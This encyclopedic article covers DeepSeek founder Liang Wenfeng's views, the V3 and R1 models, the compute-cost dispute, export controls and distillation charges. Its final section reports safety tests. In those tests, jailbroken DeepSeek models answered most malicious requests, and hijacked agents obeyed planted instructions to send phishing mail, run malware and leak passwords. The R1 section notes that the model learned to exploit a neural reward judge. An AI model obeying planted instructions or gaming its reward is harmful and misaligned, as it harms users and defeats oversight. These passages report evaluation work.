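# Liang Wenfeng on AGI, open source and DeepSeek's strategy

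## Liang's path to DeepSeek and his interviews of 2023 and 2024

Liang Wenfeng (born 1985) is a Chinese engineer and investor who co-founded the hedge fund High-Flyer and, in 2023, founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence laboratory in Hangzhou. DeepSeek builds large language models, which are programs that learn to predict what comes next in huge amounts of text and can then answer questions or write code. Its models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters (the weights) and run them. Liang calls this "open source", though DeepSeek usually does not release its training data or full training code. His stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). He has no fixed definition of AGI, but in his early statements he used the term to mean a machine with human-like intelligence.

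Liang seldom speaks in public. The Economist found very little public material on him in *DeepSeek poses a challenge to Beijing as much as to Silicon Valley* (2025). Ma (2025) reported in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* that neither of his companies immediately answered requests to interview him, even on the day DeepSeek's success sank American technology shares. His views are known mainly from two long interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves and from a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting. Feng (2026) described the transcript in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it.

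Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) published the first interview in *The Madness of High-Flyer* on 23 May 2023, and the second followed on 17 July 2024. Yu clearly admired Liang and called him a techno-idealist, but she pressed him on money and on copying. Cosmia Nebula translated both interviews into English, and ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated translation of the second. The two translations of the second interview differ in places, where the Chinese text in Waves (暗涌) is authoritative.

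### From Zhanjiang to the Firefly clusters

Liang grew up near Zhanjiang, on China's southern coast, where his father taught primary school. He entered Zhejiang University at 17, studied electronics and communication engineering, and earned a master's degree in 2010, according to *How DeepSeek's millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek* (Lazarus, 2025). While others around him became programmers at big companies, Liang rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried to apply AI to one field after another until it worked in finance. A friend who later founded the drone maker DJI wanted him to come to Shenzhen to build flying machines.

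In 2013 Liang set up an investment firm called Jacobi, and in 2015 he and several college friends founded High-Flyer, which uses computer models to trade. Its assets passed 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) in August 2021, according to Xinmin Weekly (2025). Losses and a regulatory crackdown followed, and by early 2025 it reportedly managed about $8 billion.

High-Flyer meanwhile bought graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and are used to train AI models. By Liang's count, it had about 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The fund's first large cluster, Firefly I, cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 GPUs. Firefly II, begun in 2021, cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Yu wrote in 2023 that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs. The timing of these purchases mattered because the United States began restricting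 exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. One of Liang's business partners later told the Financial Times that nobody had taken the plan for a 10,000-chip cluster seriously, and that it had seemed possible only for very large companies like ByteDance and Alibaba.

### The interview of May 2023

High-Flyer announced its move into AI research in April 2023 and named the new company DeepSeek a month later. Asked why a fund would do this, Liang said that many of High-Flyer's first employees had worked on AI and had tried many fields before they succeeded in finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things they could do next. He said the work had no direct connection with trading. He planned to develop models rather than applications, starting with language models and moving on to models that process images. He thought language models were probably a step toward AGI and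 already saw early traits of it in them.

Liang based this plan on the idea that human thinking may be a process in language: "You think you're thinking, but you're actually weaving language in your head." If so, a program that has mastered language also has the material of thought, and a language model could lead to human-like AGI. He presented this as a guess and offered no evidence for it. He told Yu that finding out whether it was true excited him most about the project.

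Liang also gave curiosity as his reason for acquiring the chips. He said insiders had seen a new era begin in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet cut error rates in image recognition, and that OpenAI's GPT-3 made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a great deal of computing power. When Yu suggested that High-Flyer must have wanted the cluster to predict prices, Liang replied that a few GPUs would have been enough for that.

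Lazarus describes High-Flyer's turn to AI in 2023 as a pivot, under pressure from regulators, towards a field that China increasingly favoured. The dates fit both this account and the more romantic one. High-Flyer began Firefly II in 2021, when the fund was at its largest, so the project is hard to explain as a retreat from trading. But the firm decided to set up a separate AI company after the losses.

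Much of the conversation was about money. Liang said that copying an existing model is cheap because, with public papers and code, it takes only a few training runs or some further training of a finished model. Research costs more because it takes many experiments and comparisons, and better people to run them. He had approached venture capital firms and found them wary, since they need to sell their stakes eventually and want products soon. High-Flyer would have to pay from its research budget and, if necessary, from some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

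Liang conceded that he could probably find no commercial reason for the project. Nebula translates his explanation as "it's not profitable", but the Chinese phrase, which Xinmin Weekly reprinted, is closer to "it isn't worth the outlay". He added that OpenAI's early backers had surely not been thinking about returns either. He compared the cluster to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and people in the house are eager to play.

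In 2023 Liang was more guarded about openness than his later reputation suggests. He said DeepSeek could share "most" of its training results and combine this with commercial business. He wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, so that a few people and companies would not monopolize the technology. This argument concerns who benefits; Liang did not discuss what else might follow from giving everyone a very capable model, and Yu did not ask. The dangers of AGI do not come up in either interview. ChinaTalk noticed the same gap in DeepSeek's mission statement, which mentions curiosity about the mystery of AGI but not safety, competition or the stakes for humanity.

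### The interview of July 2024: prices and compute

By the time of the second interview, DeepSeek had started a price war. Developers pay for language models by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. In May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model, at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens. Yu put this at about a seventh of the cost of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Two design changes had made V2 cheap to run. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses what the model must hold in memory about earlier text, and a mixture of experts passes each token through only a small part of the network.

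Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, cut prices five days later, but Liang did not count this as matching DeepSeek because the cut applied only to an entry-level product. ByteDance was the first to lower the price of its flagship model to DeepSeek's level, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said he was surprised, because the big companies' costs were much higher than DeepSeek's and he had not expected them to sell at a loss.

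Liang's own rule was neither to subsidize nor to make exorbitant profits, and DeepSeek priced V2 slightly above cost. Yu concluded that the company was profitable, but she and Liang were discussing only the margin on running a finished model. That margin is good evidence that the design was efficient. It does not show whether DeepSeek could ever pay for its research this way, and neither of them gave figures. Liang expected two or three of the six other Chinese start-ups building large models to survive. Zhipu and MiniMax have since listed on the stock market, Securities Times (证券时报) reports, and Moonshot AI was still launching models in July 2026. These three survivors match the upper end of his estimate.

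Most Chinese developers at the time simply took over the structure of Llama. Yu wanted to know why DeepSeek had gone to the trouble of designing its own. Liang answered that the destination was AGI, and that a lab with limited resources needs better structures to get there. He then put a number on China's handicap:

- In model structure and training dynamics (how learning proceeds during training), the best Chinese work lagged the best foreign work by perhaps a factor of two. A Chinese lab therefore needed twice the compute for the same result.
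- In data efficiency there was perhaps another factor of two. A Chinese lab had to train on twice as much data, and putting twice the data through a model of the same size takes twice the compute.

The two factors of two multiply to give a fourfold gap in compute. If the best foreign lab needed 1,000 GPUs for a month to train a model, its Chinese counterpart would have needed 4,000 GPUs for a month, or 1,000 for four months. In Waves, Liang clearly compares the best in China with the best abroad. Nebula's translation instead makes the comparison with "the best domestic or foreign level", and the estimate makes no sense on that reading.

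The figure is rough, because Liang hedged both factors, cited no measurements, and assumed the two gaps are independent. It also covers only know-how, so any shortage of good chips would add to it. Still, closing either gap would halve the figure, which shows why he cared about architecture. He said money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. He had no short-term plans to raise funds, though two years later DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Guiji Guancha Pro (2026).

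### Moats

Yu asked what moat, or lasting advantage over competitors, DeepSeek would have if it published everything it invented. Liang replied that a moat built on secrecy is short-lived in the face of disruptive technology, and that OpenAI could not stop others from catching up by keeping its models closed. He said DeepSeek's value lay in its team, whose members accumulate know-how and form an organization able to innovate. In his view, DeepSeek lost little by publishing and gained respect, which attracts engineers.

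Translations of Liang's remarks on open source vary. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says that open source and papers "do not cost us anything", while in the version Ma quotes, they "don't result in significant losses". In the original Chinese, Liang says that DeepSeek has not really lost anything by them. He also describes open source as more a cultural act than a commercial one, which is a stronger claim than "cultural, not just commercial" in Ma's version, and a stranger one for the head of a company.

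A rival that downloads DeepSeek's weights can run the model on its own machines, sell access to it and adapt it by further training. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, lists lower barriers to research and the freedom to host a model oneself among the benefits of DeepSeek's releases, and competitors share these benefits. The papers may help rivals even more. An AI researcher told Yu that a proposal to alter the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, would normally be dropped at the planning stage because most people lack the confidence to pursue it. DeepSeek spent months getting MLA, its altered attention mechanism, to work, and rivals who read the paper know that it works before they try it.

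Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the end product of training, but no record of the failed experiments, no usable copy of the training data and no hint of the next design. Liang gave Nvidia as an example. He said its graphics chips contain no secrets in theory, but a competitor would need time to assemble a team and catch up with the next generation, so the real moat is wide. On this view, the advantage comes from repeatedly being early, which depends on people, who can leave. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Ma, DeepSeek pays on the scale of ByteDance, so maintaining the advantage is a continuing expense.

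DeepSeek may also have less computing capacity than a rival. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Releasing a model's weights lets other companies serve it on their own chips. A developer short of hardware can then reach more users, but the companies hosting the model can keep the customers. Liang could accept that trade-off in 2024 because DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and cloud services were not his main goal. He hoped that other companies would build their businesses on DeepSeek's models while DeepSeek did the research.

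Liang's claim that secrecy does not keep competitors out has been more strongly supported by later events than his claim that a good team does. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, profiled four notable families of Chinese open-weight models and found a wide range of developers behind them. Neither closed models nor DeepSeek's team kept these companies out. Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether any of their strategies for earning money from open models will last.

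Yu also asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done. "We will not change to closed source," Liang said. He explained that having a strong technical ecosystem first was more important. The word "first" is also in the Chinese, and it ties his reason, though not necessarily his promise, to a stage of development.

### Originality and talent

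Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years people often cited, and that China would always follow unless this changed. In his view, Chinese companies had taken Moore's law for granted for thirty years, waiting at home for better hardware and software to arrive every 18 months, while generations of engineers in a Western-led technical community produced that progress. He wanted China to contribute instead of free-riding. He also thought many Chinese chip designs fail because their makers have no such community around them and get their information second-hand, so somebody in China has to work at the frontier.

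Liang blamed a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organize talented people, rather than a lack of capital, since ByteDance and Tencent earn profits that are large by world standards. When ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and large companies decided that the gap was too wide and turned to applications.

Liang was modest about how original V2 was. He called it a very ordinary innovation by American standards and said it surprised Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had made it. Xinmin Weekly was harsher about R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. In its view, R1 proved only that Liang could make a model nearly as good as OpenAI's latest. That is a fair judgement of the result, but it leaves out the method, which is where Liang located DeepSeek's originality in the interview, above all in the structure of the model.

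The people who built V2 were all local, and none had returned from overseas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, had written of "inscrutable wizards", but Liang said there were none, only new graduates of top universities, people a few years out of college, and interns in the fourth or fifth year of a doctorate (both English versions omit that they were interns). He said the world's top 50 researchers might not be in China, but perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself. In 2023 he had already defended hiring inexperienced people, arguing that an experienced person will say at once how to do a thing, while a beginner has to work out what suits the present case. High-Flyer had hired its two main salespeople on the same principle. One had traded in German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage, and they achieved nothing in their first year.

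Liang said that DeepSeek had no hierarchy or departments. Anyone with an idea could use the training cluster's GPUs without approval and recruit any interested colleague. MLA began this way, when a young researcher who had been summarizing how attention mechanisms had changed over the years thought of an alternative. Management then formed a team around the idea. Liang acknowledged that DeepSeek chose ideas from the bottom up but worked from the top down once one looked promising. He also said that many of his researchers cared far more about research than about money, though DeepSeek paid salaries comparable to ByteDance's.

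### Three bets and a date

DeepSeek had no agreed roadmap to AGI, even internally, but it had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (models that handle images and other material besides text), and natural language. Mathematics and code appealed to Liang because, like the board game Go, they are closed systems in which a computer can check whether an answer is right, so a model might reach a high level by practising on its own. He added that multimodality, and learning by taking part in the real human world, might also be necessary. This weakens his 2023 conjecture that thinking might be nothing more than language, which would mean a model did not need to see.

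Liang said in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years, but that it would come "in our lifetimes". Those estimates correspond to July 2026, 2029 and 2034. He gave no probabilities for them and did not say how anyone would recognize AGI, so his answer is more an expression of confidence than a forecast. The earliest date has passed, and two months before it Liang was still describing the next step to investors.

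## The V3 and R1 models and the dispute over compute

In December 2024, five months after Liang's second interview, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek described both models in detailed papers, so outsiders can see where most of the savings came from.

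### Less memory and less arithmetic

A language model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token, called keys and values. The keys determine how relevant that token is to the next one, and the values hold the information it contributes. In a long conversation, there are so many of these numbers that the GPU spends more time fetching them than calculating with them.

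MLA reduces the number of values the model has to store for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 128 attention heads, which relate tokens to each other in parallel. For each token, every head has a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so a standard design would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576, about a fifty-seventh as many. A learned matrix compresses the token's data into 512 numbers, from which V3 can reconstruct the keys and values, and the other 64 encode the token's position.

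Other developers had already reduced the store by letting several attention heads share keys and values, so the advantage over competing models was smaller. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the store at 70 kilobytes per token for V3, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama.

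V3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic needed to process each token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, plus one that every token uses. The model scores all 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

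This design still requires all 671 billion parameters to sit in memory, spread over many GPUs, and the GPUs have to send tokens to wherever the right experts are. If a few experts receive too many tokens, their GPUs fall behind while others sit idle. Developers usually penalize this imbalance during training, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The bias affects which experts are chosen but not how their outputs are weighted.

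DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for China after the American export rules of October 2022. Slow links are a particular problem for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3, so DeepSeek sent each token to at most four machines, arranged the work so that the chips calculated while data was in transit, and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which halves the memory needed for the weights.

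The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek's models. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google used one for translation in 2020 and that the French company Mistral used one in a language model in January 2024. DeepSeek's contributions were a finer division into experts, MLA, and making all of this work on restricted hardware. This fits Liang's modest description of V2.

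### Learning to reason from right answers

R1 tested Liang's bet on mathematics and code. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, the method used to train R1. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and shifts towards those that earn rewards. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs a second model, called a critic, to predict the reward. An answer counts as good only if it beats that prediction. The critic is often as large as the model being trained.

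GRPO does without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the group's average reward serves as the expectation. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer gets 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. With three right answers and one wrong, the figures are about +0.58 and −1.73, so the rarer result always counts for more. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

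In DeepSeek's main paper on the two reasoning models, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), carefully tuned PPO nearly matched GRPO on a mathematics test. GRPO's advantage is therefore mostly that it is simpler and takes less compute.

For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3's base model, without first showing it worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions that the model answered 16 times. Simple programs scored the answers, giving equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required format. DeepSeek did not use another neural network as a judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such a judge's flaws.

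R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of the model's many answers to each problem. The model's reasoning also grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. It used the word "wait" much more often after about training step 8,000.

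DeepSeek presents this as reasoning that emerged from the right incentives, but the paper also gives reasons for caution. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both the score and the length jumped then. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning probably strengthened abilities the model already had in a weak form, which is still a striking result for such a simple reward.

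R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on thousands of readable solutions and applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only two points above R1-Zero, and OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. The extra stages helped far more with ordinary requests, raising the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, from 24.7 for R1-Zero to 87.6 for R1. At the time, these scores put an open-weight model level with o1.

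The approach has worked only where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it could not reliably check them. It still had to use a neural network to judge helpfulness, and did so only for the last 400 training steps because longer training led the model to exploit that network.

Liang is the last-named author of DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its mixture of experts, as cited in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), and a co-author of Zhao and colleagues. He is also a contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, though not one of its 18 core contributors, and he is not an author of *DeepSeekMath*. The author lists support what he told Yu about his staff. *DeepSeekMath* lists first three people who did the work as interns, and all three became core contributors to R1. None of the 18 had left DeepSeek when it revised the R1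 paper, which is some evidence for his view that the team is the moat.

### The $5.6 million claim

The best-known number about DeepSeek is its estimate of V3's training cost, which comes from a small table in the V3 report. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The revised R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, added the same calculation for R1.

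| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

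The V3 figure is plausible. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and at 250 billion operations per token, that comes to 3.7 trillion trillion operations. Doing this in 2.664 million GPU-hours would require each GPU to perform about 390 trillion operations a second. That is below the H800's rated peak, which is nearly 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones.

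But that figure is the price of a single successful run. In the same passage, DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on designs, algorithms and data. Bank of America called the claim "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That is a fair criticism of how people used the number, but not of the report, which disclosed the omissions.

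The total also omits salaries and hardware purchases. High-Flyer's Firefly II cluster alone cost about 25 times the V3 figure. DeepSeek did not train V3 on that cluster's A100 chips, but it used A100s to test its R1 methods on a smaller model, and the $294,000 figure for R1 excludes those trials. Building R1 from scratch would also mean paying for V3, for a combined $5.87 million, which still excludes the cost of the research behind the models.

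### Chips and the race

In late January 2025 investors began to fear that cheap training would reduce demand for chips. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, noted that Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one day. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's App Store the same week, according to NBC DFW.

The episode also reopened the argument over export controls. Liang's 2024 complaint about the chip ban suggests the controls were working in at least one sense, yet DeepSeek had made an excellent model.

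Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known defence of the controls in an essay on 29 January 2025. He argued that DeepSeek had not broken with the trend, and *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (Willison, 2025) highlights his explanation that the field constantly finds ways to make models more efficient. *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes him as writing that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal lower cost. On R1, PYMNTS quotes him as saying that reasoning models were at a temporary "crossover point" where several companies could make good ones, and that this would end as everyone spent more on training.

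Amodei concluded that the controls had become more important. Chips still matter when training gets cheaper because performance improves with compute, so an idea that halves the cost of training a given model also lets a lab with more chips train a better one. When both sides know the same methods, the side with more chips leads. DeepSeek makes this more likely by publishing its methods, which its American rivals can use on larger clusters.

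Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued the opposite, that the controls may be speeding up China's progress by pushing Chinese engineers to use limited computing resources more efficiently, while American companies lose sales.

DeepSeek's papers contain evidence for both sides. Much of the engineering in V3 exists because the H800's links are slow, as Brookings would expect. But Zhao and colleagues also calculated how fast V3 could generate text under ideal conditions. The limit was 67 tokens a second on its existing network and about 1,200, or 18 times as many, with the much faster links of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. These are theoretical limits, but they suggest that DeepSeek's methods, which scarcity may well have produced, would be more useful on better hardware and are a poor substitute for it.

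V3 is also a weak test of whether the controls can work, because DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which the first version of the controls allowed Nvidia to sell to China until the United States tightened them in October 2023. The effect of the stricter rules would appear only in later models. In May 2026, Liang was still discussing a chip shortage and a lag behind the United States with investors.

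Amodei had a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but his argument was also about safety. He called the controls existentially important but said DeepSeek's staff were not adversaries. A week later Schneider (2025) interviewed him for *ChinaTalk* about whether a race between the United States and China was inevitable and how readily DeepSeek's models generated information about bioweapons. Controls that preserve an American lead could leave more time for safety work, but only if the leading companies use the lead for that. They may also make the rivalry more bitter and safety agreements harder to reach. In September 2026 China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

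### The distillation accusations

The ministry was responding to a different charge, that Chinese companies had trained their models on the outputs of American ones. This technique, called distillation, is common. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and released them. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most direct published answer is in the revised R1 paper, where it says that the training data for V3's base model came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, but DeepSeek denies deliberately adding their outputs in the final phase of that training.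 This denial covers the base model. For R1's later stages, DeepSeek describes reasoning examples that came from its own models, but it gives no comparable account of the older V3 fine-tuning data that R1 partly reused.

Anthropic made a more specific accusation a year later. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* puts DeepSeek's share at more than 150,000 exchanges, aimed at Claude's reasoning, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax.

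Even 150,000 exchanges could be useful. R1's fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples, averaging some 5,400 tokens each. If the Claude exchanges were equally long, they would equal nearly a fifth of that set, but only about 0.005% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3's base model. Data on that scale could improve a model's reasoning style or its skill at particular tasks, but it could not replace the main training run, where MLA and the mixture of experts save the most.

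On 8 September 2026, several American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures. At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered reports in October that the two companies had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

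If the charges are true, they weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone, because a lab without enough chips can pay to use another company's model and train on its answers. They would also cast doubt on Liang's claim that DeepSeek has moved from imitation to originality, though not on the value of MLA or GRPO, which other developers can examine and use.

How much distillation contributed to DeepSeek's models remains unknown. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's charge within a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice, and EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation. An American company can see which accounts sent which questions and may be able to trace those accounts to a lab, but it cannot see what the lab did with the answers. DeepSeek could settle much of the matter by publishing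 its fine-tuning data.

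## Safety tests, censorship and governments since January 2025

Liang has said almost nothing in public about the dangers of AI, either in the Waves interviews or since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies twice a year, records that DeepSeek's leaders do not discuss extreme risks. In the leaked transcript of his May 2026 investor meeting, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, he describes AI that develops its own successors as a gradual stage on the way to AGI, without mentioning any danger.

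The revised R1 paper in Nature, to which Liang contributed, comes closest to an exception. Its ethics statement acknowledges that people can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, that stronger reasoning makes such content more usable, and that anyone can weaken a public model's protections by training it further.

Official pressure may explain some of the silence. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to deal with the media without approval. But Liang was just as quiet on the subject in 2023 and 2024, and it is not taboo in China. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, notes in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will escape human control.

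### What DeepSeek's staff have said

The fullest statement from anyone at DeepSeek came in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, where six Hangzhou start-ups known as the "Six Little Dragons" shared a stage. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* identifies the speaker as Chen Deli, a senior researcher, and calls this the company's first public appearance in nearly a year. Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* names him as Victor Chen.

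Chen expected a "honeymoon" of three to five years in which people and AI would achieve more together, and thought companies should make the technology cheap and familiar during that time. In five to ten years, AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should warn the public which jobs would go first. In ten to twenty years, it might replace most jobs and disrupt the social order, and companies would have to act as "guardians of humanity".

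This goes well beyond anything Liang has said, but Chen was talking mainly about work. He said companies must at least protect human safety, without explaining what would threaten it or how DeepSeek was addressing the threat. His timetable is also hard to reconcile with Liang's. Liang's 2024 estimates for the arrival of AGI ranged from 2026 to 2034, while on Chen's timetable guardians would not be needed until about 2035.

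Chen did not think anyone could stop or slow the process. He argued that some company will always press ahead, and that the way to make exceptional profits from AI is to capture the value of the human labour it replaces. This is a good reason to doubt that one company could end the race by dropping out, but it does not rule out an agreement among many. In 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. Such a pause would need companies like DeepSeek to take part.

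### Outside tests of the models

The American government's testing body for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it compared R1, the later version R1-0528 and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Two of the results concern security:

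- **Jailbreaking**, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Agent hijacking**, in which an attacker plants instructions to divert a model from its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to obey as agents built on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

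R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so these are the company's best results. The gaps are too wide to dismiss as a quirk of the test. Still, NIST's summary gives no separate jailbreaking figure for gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model tested and the fairest comparison. It also does not specify whether CAISI ran the downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service, which can add its own filters. The evaluation also had a political purpose. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and as proof of American dominance.

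DeepSeek gives a milder account of R1 in Nature, rating the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much higher when a separate risk-control system screens the conversation. This is compatible with CAISI's result, since the American models in CAISI's comparison were more than a year newer than that GPT-4o. But the risk-control system protects only people who use a service that runs it, so anyone who downloads the weights gets only the model's built-in safety.

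A later test casts some doubt on the hosted service too. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own interface for developers. The model refused every request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism when it was plainly worded, but complied with 98–100% of them under adversarial prompting. The result shows that whatever screening DeepSeek applied to developers' requests was not enough, but it does not show that DeepSeek is worse than its rivals, because no other models were tested.

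Struppek and colleagues also argue that a company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix a weakness for everyone at once, while DeepSeek cannot fix copies of its open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Liang's argument that openness spreads access and prevents monopoly does not address this drawback.

The harm a poorly protected model can do depends on how capable it is. CAISI tested V4 Pro's capabilities in April 2026, running the weights on chips it rented. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5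 solved 71%.

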